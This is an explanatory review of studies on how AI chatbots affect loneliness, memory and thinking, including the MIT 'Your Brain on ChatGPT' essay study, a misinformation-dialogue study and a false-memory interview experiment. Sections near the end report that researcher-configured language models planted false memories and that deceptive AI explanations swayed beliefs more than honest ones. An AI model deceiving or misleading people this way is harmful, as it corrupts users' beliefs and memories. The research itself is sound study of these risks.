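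The study had 12,365 participants. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026) reports that, relative to the others, people in the AI group felt lonelier and more depressed, were less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. It describes the effects as "consistently adverse across outcome categories". People still enjoyed the conversations, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and make someone a little less inclined to phone a friend or go out.

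This is the best evidence so far that chatbots can make people lonelier. It does not follow that the effect is large. Fréget and colleagues' abstract lists the directions of the effects without their sizes, and a sample this big can detect very small ones. With the usual thresholds, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For the 4,000 people per group that the plan allowed for, this is 0.06. If loneliness scores varied by a standard deviation of two points on the plan's scale from 3 to 9, the study could pick up a difference of about an eighth of a point. The same formula gives 0.22 for two modes in the MIT and OpenAI trial, with about 327 people each. Adjusting for starting scores improves on both figures. Even so, the October version's null result leaves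 room for differences between chatbot designs that a French-sized sample would have found.

It is also unclear how much of the French result is due to AI. One group was told to discuss personal matters with a chatbot every day for a month, and the other had no equivalent task. Writing about worries in a diary might have had the same effect, which is why Li's team included a journal. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, so anyone who already believed that chatbots are isolating could have answered accordingly. The increase in dinners eaten alone is somewhat harder to explain that way, since people had to count them. The experiment compared a daily personal conversation with ordinary life, so it did not test whether an hour a day is worse than five minutes. Critics of the trial had asked for people to be randomly assigned to heavy or light use, but none of these experiments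 did that.

### Similar use, different people

An average can also hide opposite responses among users. Before the ChatGPT studies, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotion), social network size and problematic use did. The full model explained about half of the variation in loneliness.

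In this model, problematic use linked chatbot use to loneliness. People who used a companion more tended to have more trouble controlling their use, and those who had such trouble tended to be lonelier. The strength of the connection depended on how attractive people found the chatbot as a social partner. A study that measures only time spent could not distinguish someone who talks to a companion every night for enjoyment from someone who spends the same hours because they cannot stop.

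Liu and colleagues also grouped users with similar answers into seven clusters. In one, "socially fulfilled dependent users" relied on their chatbot and had satisfying social lives. In another, people used theirs moderately and were lonely. These clusters suggest that emotional dependence is not a reliable sign of loneliness, and that no single number of minutes is safe for everyone. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, they cannot tell what put people in their clusters. Compulsive use could as easily follow from loneliness as lead to it.

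The French researchers planned to look for such differences in an experiment by comparing the effects on people who did and did not start out lonely, and on single people and those in couples. Because they randomly chose whom to ask to talk to an AI within each group, a difference in effects between groups would be much stronger evidence that some people are more at risk than a survey could provide.

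## What the research says about thinking and memory

The loneliness studies relied on people's reports of how they felt. Thinking and memory are easier to test, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can do alone. The Media Lab's best-known study of this kind compared people who wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. It introduced the term "cognitive debt", which other researchers have since used.

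### What cognitive debt means

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) credits Cunningham with coining the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe software teams that ship immature code to save time and later find that its flaws bring their work almost to a standstill. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the metaphor to the mind, defining cognitive debt as a condition in which repeated reliance on systems such as chatbots replaces the mental effort that independent thinking requires. In this account, the person saves effort now but later has weaker critical thinking, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation.

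Other researchers use "cognitive debt" differently. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the debt is everything a person has produced with AI but could not reproduce, check or correct alone. People add to it by outsourcing hard steps and reduce it through practice. In software research, Storey uses the term for a team's shrinking understanding of its own code.

Ordinary delegation does not necessarily create cognitive debt. An accountant who uses a calculator for long division could still do it on paper and would notice an absurd answer. Overreliance is a separate problem: accepting an AI's answers even when they are wrong. A student might accept only correct answers and still never learn to find them. Cognitive debt is supposed to lead to a lasting loss of skill. To demonstrate that loss, researchers would have to test people without AI, some time after they had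 used it, and compare them with similar people who had never used it.

### The essay experiment

Nataliya Kosmyna, a Media Lab research scientist, designed and ran the study. Maes is the last author and gave feedback on the design and an early draft. The subject fits AHA's interest in comprehension and agency, but the program did not fund the work. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) report in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* that the study had no funding.

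The team randomly assigned 54 people, most of them students at five universities around Boston, to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. Another could use any website but no AI, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question from the SAT, a US college admissions test. One question was "Is having too many choices a problem?" Participants wore a 32-electrode headset while writing.

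Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools. The researchers swapped their conditions without warning, so the former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and the others used ChatGPT for the first time in the study. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about. The study took four months.

After each essay, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from it without looking and to say how much of the essay was their own work.

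| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

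The zero in the first row is the study's most striking result, but participants did not yet know they would be asked to quote their essays. Once they knew, most ChatGPT users could do it. This suggests that they had paid little attention to the text the first time, and gives no reason to think ChatGPT had made them unable to remember it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in their critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that people who used a search engine quoted as well as people with no tools. If every kind of outside help built up cognitive debt, the search group should have done worse.

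The findings on ownership are harder to interpret. After the first session, three ChatGPT users said the essay was not theirs at all, and nobody in the other groups said this. But ChatGPT had written part of some essays, so a low sense of ownership may have been accurate.

### What the brain recordings can show

Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up small voltage changes at the scalp. Kosmyna and colleagues used it to estimate connectivity, meaning how well the recent signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. They began with a standard equation:

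X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + A₂X(t−2) + … + AₚX(t−p) + E(t)

X(t) is the set of readings at time t, each matrix A contains the weights of earlier readings at every electrode, and E(t) is the part of X(t) that earlier readings do not predict. The team used the weights to calculate a connectivity score for each pair of electrodes in each frequency band, reducing the score when two electrodes were linked only through others.

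The group without tools generally had the strongest connectivity. In the alpha band, which researchers associate with attention to one's own thoughts, 79 connections were significantly stronger in that group and 42 were significantly stronger in the ChatGPT group. In the theta band, which researchers associate with working memory, the counts were 65 and 29. Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that connectivity fell as outside support increased, but they also report higher total theta connectivity with ChatGPT (0.920) than with a search engine (0.826), which does not fit that conclusion.

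The number of comparisons is also a problem. If the groups did not differ, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce 50 significant results on average. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how the correction was done or which tests it included.

Lower connectivity can mean that people put less effort into a task while they had help, which is plausible and unsurprising. It can also reflect a different strategy, less motivation or more efficient processing. It does not by itself mean worse thinking, and it cannot show damage. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret it in more than one way. They suggested that connectivity fell over three sessions in the ChatGPT group because people's brains had become more efficient at a familiar task, but they described former ChatGPT users' low connectivity in the fourth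 session as under-engagement.

### Why nine people matter so much

The ChatGPT group had ChatGPT in each of the first three sessions, so those sessions can only show what people do while using it. Any claim about a lasting negative effect depends on the nine people from that group who later wrote without it.

The former ChatGPT users' alpha and beta connectivity was below the highest levels that the no-tools group had reached in earlier sessions, which Kosmyna and colleagues take as a sign of cognitive debt. However, the no-tools group reached those levels after practice at writing unaided, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study. Their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's had been in its first session. The study had no group of people writing alone for the fourth time on a familiar topic, which would have been a fairer comparison.

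Kosmyna and colleagues report the quoting test in two incompatible ways, so it does not settle whether the difficulty persists after people stop using ChatGPT. According to their results section, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users quoted their unaided essays correctly, while only one of the nine people now using ChatGPT did. According to their discussion section, the former ChatGPT users were the ones who failed. Stanković and colleagues noticed the contradiction too, and Kosmyna's team does not appear to have published a reply.

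The clearest sign of a lasting difference is that all nine people from the no-tools group recognized the three topics they had written about, while only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did (p ≈ 0.009 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). Former ChatGPT users also reused phrases that had been common in the ChatGPT essays, such as "before speaking". These results suggest that the former ChatGPT users had engaged less with their earlier essays. Remembering a topic is different from being able to write, though, and human teachers gave their unaided essays relatively high marks.

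With nine people in each group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 1.3 standard deviations, using the same formula as for the loneliness experiments above (2.8 × √(1/9 + 1/9)). The study could therefore easily have missed a large effect on skill or exaggerated a small one.

### "Brain rot"

Time (2025) covered the paper a week after its release on 10 June 2025, and coverage spread worldwide. The Irish Times' *How AI and social media contribute to 'brain rot'* (2025) calls it the year's most high-profile study of AI's effects on the brain. Nguyen, in *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use*, writes that an MIT study found AI "is rotting our brains". As late as September 2026, the headline of Betts's *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study* called the results "horrifying".

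Kosmyna and Hauptmann had asked journalists to avoid such language, including the terms "brain rot", "damage", "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". Asked whether chatbots make people "dumber", they answered "No!" They also complained that many people had used chatbots to summarize the paper. Some summaries are badly wrong, whether or not a chatbot wrote them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes a programming task that was not in the experiment and reports that ChatGPT increased people's mental load, whereas Kosmyna and colleagues had inferred the opposite.

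Still, the paper's wording invited some of the alarm. It has a heading on cognitive "deficiency", refers to "skill atrophy" and claims to demonstrate "a likely decrease in learning skills". On the project website, the team puts that last point more mildly, calling only for more research into "any potential changes in learning skills", and warns readers to treat every conclusion as preliminary.

The paper still had only one version in October 2025. Kosmyna and Hauptmann said in 2025 that peer review had begun, but *PAUSE* (2026) still cited the paper as a preprint in September 2026. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a later EEG study of people programming with AI, is not a replication because all of its participants used AI.

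Some evidence of lasting harm comes from a much larger dataset. *PAUSE* cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they retained. Nobody assigned those students to use AI, so other changes over the decade may have contributed.

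### Spotting fake news after a month of help

Maes's students have tested people's unaided skill more directly. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants first judged alone whether four news photos with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same four with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

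People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when they had the chatbot's help. On the new items immediately afterward, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. The week 0 baseline was their accuracy just after their first conversations with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as being from "before the study started".

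The test at the start of each session is better evidence about lasting skill, because participants had been away from the chatbot for two weeks. On that test, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). People clearly did not get better at spotting fakes, and they may have got worse, but most of the measured decline appeared right after they had used AI. Fatigue could explain part of that decline, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so harder items in week 4 could also have lowered accuracy.

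This experiment also shows why overreliance is a separate problem. The researchers had already removed every item that the chatbot misjudged, so participants were right to believe it, but they still did not learn to judge the items themselves.

### When the chatbot is wrong

Chatbots that give false information can do more direct harm. An older experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), simulated police interviews. Media Lab researchers and the memory psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed 200 people a video of a crime and then questioned most of them about it. Five questions were misleading, as a question about a robber's gun would be if the robber had carried a knife. Some people answered a written survey, some a scripted chatbot and some a chatbot running on a language model.

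Participants who talked with the language model formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. A week later, the number had not fallen. The comparison with the survey is more informative because it isolates the effect of conversation from that of misleading questions. Unlike a form, a chatbot can confirm a wrong answer and elaborate on it. Because the researchers deliberately introduced the errors, the experiment does not show how often chatbots distort memories in ordinary use.

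Explanations are meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but they carry a similar risk because they can make a mistaken AI sound more authoritative. In research on news headlines, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than its honest ones did.

### Asking instead of telling

The same researchers had already tested a different approach in 2023, when they had 204 people judge whether arguments on divisive topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with the argument, and some got the same information as a question. For example, if someone argued that a new phone mast made a village ill because people fell sick after it went up, the AI could either explain that one event following another does not prove a cause or ask the participant whether it does.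 People who got questions were better at recognizing flawed arguments than either of the other groups, even though the AI's explanations were always correct. Because the researchers assigned the type of help at random, this is good evidence that the wording made the difference, at least while people were using the AI.

Rani and colleagues looked for the same pattern over a month. When their chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake news during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, not significant) and better on new fake news afterward (0.29). When it gave the answer at the start, people tended to have lower unaided accuracy before using the AI. These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on 48 data points, the researchers tested many conversational strategies, and the 0.29 correlation had a p-value of 0.047. The chatbot also adapted to each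 person, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

Kosmyna and colleagues propose changing when people get AI, as well as how it talks to them. They recommend that students work unaided first and use AI later, because in the study's fourth session, people who had written three essays alone had much higher brain connectivity when using ChatGPT than the regular ChatGPT users had. Novelty may explain much of the difference, since the regular users' connectivity was also highest in most frequency bands the first time they used ChatGPT.

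Neither proposal changes the underlying model. A developer could make the chatbot in Rani's study ask questions before giving answers by rewriting its instructions. The burden falls on the user, since, as Danry told MIT News, there is "a trade-off between speed and effort". A chatbot that treats every request the same way will serve some users badly. Someone checking a rumor before forwarding it to their family probably just needs the right answer, while a student learning to judge sources needs practice at finding it.
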